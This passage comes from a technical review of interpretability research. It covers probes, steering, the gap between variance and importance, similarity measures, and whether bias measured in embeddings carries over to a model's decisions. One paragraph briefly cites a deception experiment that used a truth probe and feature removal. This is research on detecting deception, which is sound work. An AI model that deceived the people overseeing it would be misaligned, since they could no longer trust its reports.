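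Some of the same researchers got a different result with a larger model. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model small tree diagrams and asked it for the shortest path between two points. They found six directions in the model's activations that encoded depth and distance in the tree. When they removed these directions, accuracy collapsed about as much as when they removed the six directions along which the activations varied most.

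On mathematical word problems, removing distance directions lowered this model's accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 2.8 for random directions. In a chat model of the same size, accuracy fell by 33.8 points without the distance directions and 6.2 without random ones. Finding a path depends on the shape of the tree in a way that closing a bracket does not, so it is plausible that these results differ from those for the bracket networks. But the researchers looked for distance directions only among the ten directions along which the activations varied most. Removing any six of those ten might lower accuracy more than removing six random directions, whatever they encode.

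### Tokens that count without a readable count

The bracket study looked for information that is readable but unused. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, also found information that is used but not readable. They trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a white grid, and it did so perfectly. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes a representation, called a token, for each. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the head computes the answer from it.

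In one test, the researchers used an image with two shapes and a copy with one of them erased. They took the token for the shape present in both images and copied it from the two-shape run into the same position in the one-shape run. Although the shape was identical in both images, copying its token in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1.

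Linear probes recovered the total count poorly from these middle-layer tokens. In the final layers, the probes passed 90 percent accuracy on the same tokens, but copying them no longer changed the answer. By the middle layers, probes could also read the count from the CLS token with about 90 percent accuracy, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang suggest that the CLS token is still collecting information from the patches in the middle layers. If so, later steps would overwrite a copied CLS token, but a copied shape token could still affect the result. By the final layers this transfer is over, and the shape tokens contain a count that the model no longer uses. This must be true after the last attention step, because the shape tokens then have no route to the output head.

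The intervention and the probe may have given different results in the middle layers because changing the answer from 1 to 2 requires only a trace of another shape, whereas the probe had to pick the exact total from ten options. Copying one shape's token from a three-shape image into a version without the other two shapes raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The researchers checked 20 image pairs in one trained network and call their account of the mechanism preliminary. Still, someone who used probe accuracy to choose where to intervene would have picked the wrong layers.

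### Changing a state or pushing an answer

A successful edit may change only the model's answer and not the information from which the model normally computes it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, designed a task that distinguishes these two kinds of change. A 7-billion-parameter language model reads a series of moves in a system with eight possible states and writes the state after each move. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves.

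The researchers edited the model's internal representation of this bit just after the model wrote it, without changing the written text. If the model computes from that representation, it should get its next bit by applying the next move to the edited value. It did so in 80 percent of cases under one set of rules and 91 percent under another. Editing along the same number of random directions produced the expected bit about 2 percent of the time. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the prediction generally changed to match, so the edit had changed the state the model was computing from rather than just dictating its next bit.

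A probe could read the written bit perfectly in this model, in the original model before training, and in a version trained to give only the final state. The same edit left the next bit at chance in the last two, so only the model that had learned to write out each state used the bit.

Shih and colleagues then tested steering on two ordinary language tasks. In one, Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish after ten examples whose translations were shuffled. As a reference, the researchers copied in activations from a run with correct examples at every remaining layer, which made the model choose the right answer on all 64 test prompts. Adding a steering vector once achieved 82 percent of this effect. On a past-tense task with Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 54 percent.

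But the vectors were 26 and 77 times as large as the natural difference between the two runs. When scaled down to the natural size, they produced less than 2 percent of the reference effect. Copying the natural activation at only one layer also produced less than 2 percent. In Qwen, a vector made for a different task worked better than the intended one, producing 67 percent of the reference effect.

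The steering therefore worked without recreating, at that layer, the activations the model produces when it does the task unaided. The researchers tested one task and one layer per model and chose both because steering worked there, so how often this happens is unknown. Although the single-layer copy failed, a natural task state could still exist across several layers or words.

### Why the same direction works in one context and not in another

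Steering can also fail, as it did in the medical triage model discussed later, and the failure may depend on the input. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break down the effect of adding a small vector v to a language model's activations. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next word, and let r be a list with a 1 for every word that expresses some concept and a 0 for the rest. The matrix J converts small changes in the activations into changes in the words' scores. The total probability of the concept's words then changes by approximately

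σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv),

where σ is the standard deviation and Corr the correlation, both weighted by p.

The first factor, capacity, measures how strongly the later layers respond to v. The second, responsiveness, equals √(m(1 − m)), where m is the probability that the concept's words already have, so it is small when the concept is very unlikely in the context or already nearly certain. The last factor, alignment, is positive if v favours the concept's words over others and negative if it favours the others.

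Capacity, responsiveness and alignment all change with the context, unlike the slope of a linear head. Shafran and Geva measured them for 50 concepts in four models. Compared with cases where all three were high, the effect was 84 percent smaller when capacity was low and 95 percent smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, a direction could suppress its own concept.

In one example, they gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and added a direction for green. The predicted effect on the probability of "green" as the next word was 3.2 times as large at the earlier word "green" as at the end of the text. The end had more than three times the capacity, but its alignment was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word. A researcher who had steered only at the end could have concluded that the direction had little to do with the model's answer.

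Some of the gap between how well probes read a model's representations and how well they influence its behavior comes from how researchers train the probes. Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions with high capacity, which lowered their median accuracy only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. Steering with these probes worked better than steering with ordinary ones, by a median of 17 to 118 percent depending on the model.

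### Checking the intervention itself

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues proposed a way to test an edit before drawing conclusions from it. They train separate probes on fresh data and apply them to the edited representation. An edit is complete if these probes now predict the intended value of the target property, and selective if their predictions of other properties stay the same. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S), 2CS/(C + S), so an edit that does nothing scores zero even though it is perfectly selective.

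They tested six methods on subject-verb agreement in five language models. In the final layer of GPT-2, iterative nullspace projection scored 0.106, while nonlinear methods that change the property to its other value scored 0.96 to 0.98. On BERT, those nonlinear methods scored 0.51 to 0.55, and a linear method scored highest, at 0.835. These scores measure only whether other probes detect the intended change, not whether the model treats the edited representation as natural. They do expose removals that barely worked, and because the best method differed between models, researchers need to run the check on the model they are studying.

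## Networks that compute an easy and a hard feature: prominence is not importance

The interventions described so far all started with something the researchers already suspected was important, such as a direction or an attention link. Researchers who don't know what a network computes often look first at the largest patterns in its activations. That is a good way to choose what to test only if larger patterns tend to be more important.

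Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) checked this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using networks whose tasks they had designed.

### One input against the sum of four

Each network had four layers and produced two yes-or-no answers about a list of 32 bits. The easy answer was the value of one bit, which is a linear function of the list. The hard answer was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. Changing any one of the four reverses this answer, so no weighted sum of the bits can produce it. The other 27 bits were noise. The trained networks got both answers right on held-out examples.

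The researchers then looked at the last layer before the outputs. A linear head computes both answers from this layer, so the two features play the same role there. To measure each feature's prominence, they used its value to predict the layer's activations and calculated the share of the variance it explained. The easy feature explained over 50 percent and the hard one about 5 percent (Lampinen et al., 2025).

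Both features also passed a causal test. When the researchers pushed the network's representation along the difference between the typical representations with and without a feature, the answer for that feature flipped on every test item and the other answer stayed the same, except under extremely large pushes along the hard feature's direction. The hard answer flipped with a smaller push than the easy one.

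A representation of two numbers shows how this is possible. Let e and h be the easy and hard features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let z = (3e, h). One output is the sign of the first number and the other is the sign of the second, so both are always right. The variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90 percent of the total. If we multiply the first number by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, the easy feature's share rises to 99.9 percent, but neither output changes. This happens because variance depends on a signal's scale, and the output weights can compensate for scale.

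### What this does to two common analyses

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of representations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that varies most, and so on. Researchers often keep the first few components and discard the rest. In the trained networks, the representations formed two clusters along the first two components, separated by the easy feature, with little trace of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the networks' answers about the easy feature were still perfect, but their answers about the hard feature fell to chance and stayed there until at least four components were kept. Sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias, because they learn to reconstruct activations and large signals contribute most to the reconstruction error.

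Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares networks whose activations have different coordinates. For each network, researchers measure the distance between the representations of each pair of inputs. They then correlate the two networks' lists of distances. Here are the distances for the two-number network and for two networks that each compute only one of its features, one with z = 3e and the other with z = h.

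| The two inputs differ in | Both features | Easy only | Hard only |
|---|---|---|---|
| the easy feature | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| the hard feature | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| both | 6.3 | 6 | 2 |

With one input for each combination of e and h, the two-feature network's distances correlate above 0.99 with those of the easy-only network and at −0.44 with those of the hard-only network. Yet the two-feature network computes the hard feature as reliably as the easy one.

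Lampinen and colleagues report the same pattern in trained networks. A network that computed both features was very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard task were not particularly similar. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. The most similar network would therefore have been one that computed something else.

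### Why the easy feature takes more room

One cause is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the variance. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more variance.

The other cause is that a nonlinear feature can have several non-equivalent representations. For example, XOR is 1 when exactly one of X and Y is 1. A network could compute "X or Y" and "X and Y" and subtract "X and Y" from "X or Y", or it could compute "X but not Y" and "Y but not X" and add them.

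| X, Y | XOR | "X or Y", "X and Y" | "X but not Y", "Y but not X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The first method represents the two middle rows identically, and the second represents the top and bottom rows identically. Each discards a distinction that the other keeps, so no formula can convert one into the other. By contrast, all the natural ways of representing a linear feature can be converted into one another by a linear transformation. This helps explain why networks trained on the same hard task can look different.

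It also means that the 5 percent figure may leave out activity that is part of the hard computation. To include that activity, the researchers measured how much variance all 16 patterns of the four relevant inputs explained together. The gap between the easy and hard features remained large when the network had learned both at once. It disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

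Factors other than difficulty also affected prominence. Features explained less variance if they were rare in the training data or if a transformer reported them later in its output. Some networks reversed the usual pattern. In one task, image networks with residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour faster.

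### Small components with large effects

These were small networks on artificial tasks, but variance can be a poor measure of importance in other systems too. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained an agent to move along a track and stop in a reward zone. On half the trials no cue marked the zone, so the agent had to work out its position from its speed. The sixth principal component of its activity explained 4.1 percent of the variance, but holding that component fixed cut performance on the uncued trials by 93 percent. The network's activity stayed within its normal range, so general disruption is a less likely explanation.

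The large components mattered too. The first two tracked the agent's position. When the researchers fixed them at values for places far from the reward, the agent never stopped on the track. When they fixed them at values for places at or just before the reward zone, the agent stopped everywhere.

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the 8 largest of 768 principal components in the middle layers of GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model from 2019. These held about 95 percent of the variance, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 components, with 99.9 percent of the variance, still gave a perplexity of 145. Errors may have built up across the six layers, so these figures probably exaggerate the harm from removing components in a single layer. Salfati argues that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied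 by the output's sensitivity to it, and that principal component analysis measures only the variance.

Removing more of the activation does not necessarily change behaviour more, either. In the deception experiment described earlier, Tiwari and colleagues found that the 16 features best aligned with the truth probe made up 13.9 percent of the activation's magnitude. The features that ranked high on both their lists made up only 5.7 percent, but removing them flipped more answers than removing those 16.

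Researchers can instead choose directions by their effect on the output. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, finds a direction for each word in a model's vocabulary by averaging, over many texts, how changes in the activations affect its tendency to produce that word. When researchers suppressed activity along these directions, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex internal reasoning. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that this activity accounts for only a small part of the variance, and proves that directions chosen this way can explain arbitrarily little or much of it.

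### A causal test needs a candidate

Suppose an analyst finds the largest component in the two-answer network and reverses it, and the easy answer flips on every item. She has identified a cause of the network's behaviour, but her experiment gives her no reason to look for the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues make this point about causal tests in general. Researchers usually pick their targets with regression, clustering or principal component analysis, so their tests can confirm every target as a cause and still miss other causes.

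A strong intervention can also hide other causes. If a network answers "yes" whenever a + b is above zero, adding 100 to a will produce "yes" for any ordinary value of b. An analyst who saw only this might conclude that a alone controls the answer.

Ignoring variance and giving every direction equal weight wouldn't solve the problem. The network has two outputs, so at most two directions in its last layer can affect them, and the analysis would mostly measure noise. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible, then checking which parts the known features explain. In the two-answer network, the analyst would soon notice that her component never affects the second answer. It is much harder to list everything a language model or an animal does.

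### Computing with unreadable numbers

The hard feature is at least easy to read once someone knows to look for it, since the network's own linear head reads it. Homomorphic encryption, mentioned earlier, lets a system compute on data that is harder to read than this. One simple scheme uses an odd number p as the secret key and encrypts a bit m as m + 2r + pq, where r is a small random number and q is a large one. Anyone with the key can recover m by dividing by p and checking whether the remainder is odd.

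With p = 101, for example, 3,744 and 5,261 both stand for 1 because their remainders, 7 and 9, are odd. Their sum, 9,005, leaves a remainder of 16, which is even, so it stands for 0. Adding encrypted numbers computes XOR and multiplying them computes AND, as long as the sum or product of their remainders stays below p. Adding four encrypted bits would give the hard feature from the experiment, still encrypted. Real schemes use far larger numbers, so that nobody can feasibly read the bits without the key.

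This proves that correct computation does not require a readable representation. It doesn't show that trained networks resemble encrypted ones, since ordinary training does not reward secrecy.

### What prominence and similarity can reveal

The easy feature was prominent and controlled one of the answers, so an analyst who found it would have learned something true. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the two-answer network resembles a network that computes only the easy feature because part of what they compute is the same.

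Prominence also affects which features later heads learn to use. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's representation to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them equally. As both became more predictive, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one, much as some image classifiers rely on the background. A feature's prominence may therefore be a better guide to what a new head will learn to use than to what an existing head uses.

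Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) worked out this connection for linear heads in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. Suppose we choose a random target value for every input and fit the best linear readout of those targets from each of two representations. We then measure how well the two readouts' predictions agree and average this agreement over many random targets. If the fitting penalises large weights, the average, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, equals linear CKA, a widely used similarity score. If it penalises large outputs instead, the result is a score based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA).

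In the two-number example, CKA gives the two-feature network a similarity of 0.99 to the easy-only network and 0.11 to the hard-only one. The second score is low because a readout of the hard feature would need larger weights, which the penalty discourages. The CCA version gives 0.71 for both because it ignores scale. Both measures are correct for the constraints under which their readouts are fitted. But both average over possible tasks, so two networks can score high and still disagree on the task that matters. The scores also apply to the best new readouts, not to the head a network already has.

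### How free is the representation?

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows how much a representation can vary in a linear network with two layers of weights while the output stays the same. Such a network computes W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged but changes the representation from W₁x to QW₁x. The distances between representations, which RSA compares, can also change unless Q only rotates or reflects the representations.

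In one demonstration, a linear network placed items correctly in a hierarchy while its representations of those items formed the outline of an elephant. The researchers then reshaped the activations of a nonlinear network, trained to recognise handwritten digits, so that its activations on 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. This didn't change any of its predicted labels on the training set.

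*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that two representations containing exactly the same information about the input are functionally similar for every task that depends only on the input. "Functionally similar" here means that ideal heads could make equally good predictions from either representation. This may sound like the opposite of what Braun and colleagues claim, but their claim is about what a network outputs with the head it actually has.

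Braun and colleagues also found that requiring a linear network to be robust to noise in its weights limits this freedom. When random noise disturbs the weights, the expected error grows with the squared size of the representations plus the squared size of the readout weights. Larger representations allow smaller readout weights, so the error is lowest when the two are balanced. All solutions that achieve this balance have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, which the training data completely determine, so RSA comparisons among them are stable. Neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noise in the inputs imposes the same limit.

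Training may favour such compact solutions, and the digit network had a task-related representation before the researchers reshaped it. In their nonlinear tests, most of the altered networks were also less robust to noise in the weights. But a linear network can't compute whether the sum of four inputs is odd, so the theory doesn't predict how much of the variance a hard feature should occupy.

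## Word embeddings and the classifiers built on them: does measured bias carry over?

A word embedding is a table that gives every word one fixed vector. An algorithm learns the vectors from which words occur near each other in a large body of text. The vectors pick up stereotypes from that text, so "she" may lie closer to "wedding" and "he" closer to "salary". Many researchers assumed that a system built on such vectors would treat women and men unequally, and that editing the vectors would make it fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, cite a survey in which a third of all papers on bias in language technology dealt with embeddings, but they knew of no study that had tested the assumption.

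Here the encoder is the table of word vectors, and the consumer is whatever system developers train on top of it. Intrinsic measures of bias use only the vectors, while extrinsic measures compare the system's decisions for different groups of people.

### Measuring bias in vectors and in decisions

The most common intrinsic measure is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a word w, a list A of male words and a list B of female words, it computes

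s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B.

The test then takes the mean of s over one set of words, such as career words, and subtracts its mean over another set, such as family words. Here is an example with invented similarities.

| Word | Mean cosine with male words | Mean cosine with female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| executive | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| salary | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
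| home | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| wedding | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The career words average 0.15 and the family words −0.15, a difference of 0.30. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of the four values of s, about 0.16, gives an effect size of 1.9. An effect size of zero would mean no difference, and the maximum is 2.

WEAT's inventors designed it to show that word vectors reproduce the results of the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of people's automatic associations. Researchers later started using it to predict how a system would behave.

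The extrinsic measures are gaps between groups in recall and precision. Recall is the share of true cases that a system finds, and precision is the share of its positive decisions that are right. Suppose a hiring system accepts 80 of 100 qualified men and 60 of 100 qualified women, along with 20 unqualified people of each sex. Recall is 80 percent for men and 60 percent for women, a gap of 20 points. Precision is 80 percent for men (80 of the 100 accepted) and 75 percent for women (60 of the 80 accepted), a gap of 5 points.

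### Pushing the bias down and up

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained embeddings with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText, the second of which also builds each word's vector from fragments of its spelling. To make the embeddings more or less biased, they either removed some stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text or edited the finished vectors, pulling some pairs of words together and pushing others apart.

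For each version, they froze the embedding, trained a new system on it, and compared the embedding's WEAT score with the system's gaps. They repeated this across hundreds of models and two tasks.

The first task was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer, and a system that expects farmers to be men may get this wrong. The gap here is the system's score on stereotypical sentences minus its score on anti-stereotypical ones. The second task was detecting hate speech on Twitter, in English and Spanish. The researchers labelled 10,000 English tweets by the gender of their target, and wrote new Spanish word lists because the existing ones did not separate grammatical gender from stereotypes.

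If the assumption were right, every setting would show a positive correlation between WEAT and the gaps.

| Task and bias | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | moderate positive for precision and recall | none |
| English hate speech, gender | none for precision; for recall, positive when they edited vectors, negative when they removed sentences | same pattern, stronger |
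| Spanish hate speech, gender | none | moderate negative for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | some negative for precision | positive for recall, only when they removed sentences |

No correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in the classifiers held across all the settings. The choice of embedding algorithm could even reverse a classifier's gender gap. With unedited embeddings from the same English tweets, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

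Part of the explanation may be that the researchers trained a new classifier each time. Rescaling a coordinate changes the cosines, and therefore WEAT, but a new classifier can compensate for the change in scale, as the output weights did in the two-number network. WEAT also covers very little of the vocabulary, since each English test uses only 32 words.

### When both measures concern the same words

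Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out that the two kinds of measure often concerned different biases. One WEAT test measures whether male words lie closer to mathematics and female words to the arts, while the coreference test measures whether a system more readily links "he" to doctors and "she" to secretaries. An embedding could have either bias without the other.

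They therefore took their word lists from the data behind each extrinsic measure. For coreference, they used the occupations in the test sentences and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they picked words typical of hateful tweets or of tweets about each group, and added a comparison between white-sounding and African-American-sounding tweets. They generated 45 embeddings with different levels of bias. The table gives the range of rank correlations across both algorithms and the gaps in precision, recall and their combined score, F1.

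| Extrinsic measure | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with standard words |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For coreference, the earlier null result evidently came from the word lists. But Katô and Miyao also changed which words they edited. In the matched condition, they pushed the vectors of the tested occupations and similar words towards or away from gendered words, then measured the result on those occupations. The correlation is good evidence that moving "doctor" towards "he" changes how a system handles sentences about doctors, but weaker evidence that WEAT could rank embeddings that nobody had edited in this way.

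A good WEAT score doesn't guarantee a fair system either. When WEAT was zero, the coreference systems still scored about 0.1 higher in F1 on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones.

Katô and Miyao suggest that hate speech detection differs because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. Coreference resolution is closer to what WEAT measures, since the system has to link an occupation to a pronoun.

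The direction of the effect is also less obvious for hate speech. If the vectors associate African-American-sounding words with hateful ones, the classifier should flag more tweets containing those words. It would catch more of the real hate speech among them, which raises recall, but also flag more harmless tweets, which lowers precision. All eight correlations for precision and recall, across gender, race and the two algorithms, have the sign this reasoning predicts. Only one, at 0.33, is statistically significant, so any effect is probably small.

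### What fine-tuning adds

Most developers have since replaced fixed word vectors with pre-trained language models, whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, and they usually fine-tune these models. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to test whether bias in the original model survives fine-tuning.

In one task, the model had to predict a person's occupation from an online biography. The researchers' data source had already deleted the pronouns from the biographies, and the task covered more than 400,000 biographies and 28 occupations. The intrinsic measure was how strongly the original model preferred "she" or "he" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon". The extrinsic measure was the ratio of recall for women's biographies to recall for men's.

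Steed and colleagues removed the model's gender directions before fine-tuning, which reduced its intrinsic bias. The fine-tuned model still recognised male surgeons at 1.3 times the rate of female surgeons. Making the removal 50 times as strong left the pattern of gender gaps across occupations almost unchanged (correlation 0.96). A model fine-tuned from random weights also had much the same gaps as the pre-trained one (correlation 0.93).

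In the ordinary model, the correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias across occupations was 0.43. The researchers attribute this mostly to stereotypes that appear in both the pre-training text and the biographies. In a regression, a 10 percent increase in the share of women's biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5 percent increase in the recall ratio. Reducing the intrinsic bias by 0.3, about what the removal achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent in that ratio.

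When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the gaps barely changed, so the share of women may not be the cause. They suggest that the share is a proxy for other differences in how people write about women and men. The model with random starting weights gives better evidence than the regression does that the gaps come from the fine-tuning data, because that data was its only source of information about occupations.

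The original model mattered more in a second task, detecting toxic comments. Comments that mention some groups, such as gay people, are more likely to be wrongly flagged as toxic. Skipping pre-training or adding noise to the embeddings modestly reduced the median bias, but not the largest biases. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports a more favourable result for early intervention. Researchers fine-tuned a model on a related task with an objective that penalised bias, then fine-tuned it on the final task without one, and found that the reduction in bias could carry over.

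### Hiding gender from the measure

An edit can also improve an intrinsic score without removing the gender information. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) trained a probe to separate words that are female by definition, such as "sister", from male ones, such as "uncle", then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". The next table gives their results for BERT-large and three mitigation methods. Confidence is the average distance of the probe's output from 0.5, which means complete uncertainty. The last two columns describe classifiers that predict occupations from biographies.

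| Model | Probe accuracy | Probe confidence | Recall gap | Effect of swapping gender words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| Context-debias | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.140 | 0.051 |
| Further training on gender-swapped text | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.132 | 0.047 |
| Sent-debias | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.132 | 0.007 |

Steed and colleagues used Sent-debias, which subtracts the directions along which gendered sentences differ. It lowered the probe's confidence by nine tenths but hardly affected its accuracy, because it moved the stereotyped words close to the boundary between male and female but left most of them on the same side. A newly trained classifier can amplify such small differences.

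Tokpo and colleagues also found that intrinsic measures can contradict each other. Context-debias, which trains the model to put stereotyped words at right angles to gendered ones, cut the effect size on a version of WEAT for language models from 1.68 to 0.26, but raised a measure based on the model's word predictions from 1.30 to 1.65. Sent-debias left the WEAT effect size unchanged and lowered the prediction-based measure to 0.51. They argue that the prediction-based measure suits Sent-debias poorly, which weakens the claim that Steed and colleagues had reduced the bias before fine-tuning.

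None of the three methods clearly changed the recall gap, which varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between runs. But Sent-debias did affect the classifier's decisions. Swapping words like "she" and "he" in a biography changed the predicted probabilities by an average of 0.051 before Sent-debias and 0.007 after. The two outcomes can differ because men's and women's biographies differ in more than their gendered words, so the classifier may have stopped responding to "she" while still responding to the other differences.

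### Language models that answer directly

A developer can also prompt a language model instead of training a new head. The model's own later layers then use the representation, and because they were trained along with it, bias might carry over more easily. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews the evidence and finds it mixed. Some studies of prompting report stronger links between bias in the representation and bias in decisions than studies of fine-tuning do.

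*Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports that probes could identify users' demographics in four models, even from phrases like "as a father". But *Encoding Without Influence* (Sharma and Le, 2026) distinguishes the representation of demographics from its causal effect, and other studies have found cases where the two do not match.

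*It's How You Ask* (2026) compared two gender cues in prompts to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the writing style and the name at the end of the message. Probes recovered style with more than 97.5 percent accuracy at their best layer, and style affected the model's answers. They recovered the gender of the name less accurately, though well above chance, and the name had no effect on the answers.

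In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, a study of simulated opinion polls, Robbani (2026) found no such match. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang had earlier shown, in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, that information read from inside a model matches human opinions 52 to 66 percent better than the model's answers do. Robbani asked whether the model also arranges groups correctly relative to each other. For 169 groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, he compared the distances between their real survey answers with the distances between their representations in Mistral-7B. The correlation between the two sets of distances reached 0.63 at the best of the 1,089 locations he searched, after correcting for the size of the search.

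Yet the model's answers hardly depended on the group. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predicted answers towards the new group's real ones by about 0.004, compared with a total error of about 0.37. Robbani then patched the outputs of all 32 attention heads in layer 11 from one group's run into another's, at the word that gives the identity. The effect was clearest for groups defined by race and ideology (p = 0.002), where the patch had 42 percent of the effect of replacing the whole identity. The arrangement of these groups was one of the least accurate, with a correlation of 0.30. For groups defined by age and party, where the correlation was 0.63, the patch had a similar relative effect, but it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

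The study covered only six kinds of group and patched one model, so it can't establish that accuracy and use are unrelated in general. There may also have been little for the model to use. A probe on a single attention head came 21 to 31 percent closer to the real answers than the model did, but it could hardly rank the groups on any one question (correlations were between −0.05 and 0.07, while survey noise would have allowed more than 0.8). Averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question worked better than any probe. The arrangement of the groups was accurate only as an average over hundreds of questions.

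Other interventions show that demographic information can affect what a model does. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) located gender information in three open models and could reliably change it by patching. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans) steered a model's predictions with a gender vector.

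In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2026) removed selected sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B. This reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, but the model still recognised the demographics of names as accurately as before, so an auditor who measured only recognition would have missed the improvement. The best features to remove also depended on the task. For stereotypes about education, removing the features with the largest estimated effect on the output made the bias worse, and removing features chosen by correlation worked better.

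A hiring experiment directly tests the auditor's problem from the start of the report. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) computed a direction for expertise from sentences by self-described experts and novices. A user's race, gender or income could shift the model's activations along this direction. They then gave three models 111 résumés for an IT job, with names that suggested different races and genders, and steered their activations along the direction.

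| Model | Hiring rate, steered towards novice | Unsteered | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

So demographics affected the representation, and changing the representation affected hiring. But hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour can miss latent bias, which might surface after further training or with different prompts.

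Both links can be real without producing a gap in hiring. Steering may move the activations much further than a name does, and a yes-or-no answer changes only if the shift crosses the model's threshold. In Llama, steering could lower the hiring rate by more than half, but the expertise direction poorly predicted whom the model hired without steering. Rejected candidates often scored higher on it than accepted ones.

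## Chest X-ray classifiers and patient race: encoded, used, or neither

Neural networks can tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists generally can't do. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict self-reported race from three large collections of chest X-rays. They scored the networks by AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The networks reached 0.98 or 0.99 for Black patients, and at least 0.95 on X-rays from hospitals not in their training data.

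No simple cue explained this. Models that received the patient's age, sex, diseases and body size instead of the image reached only 0.65. Some networks still did well on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

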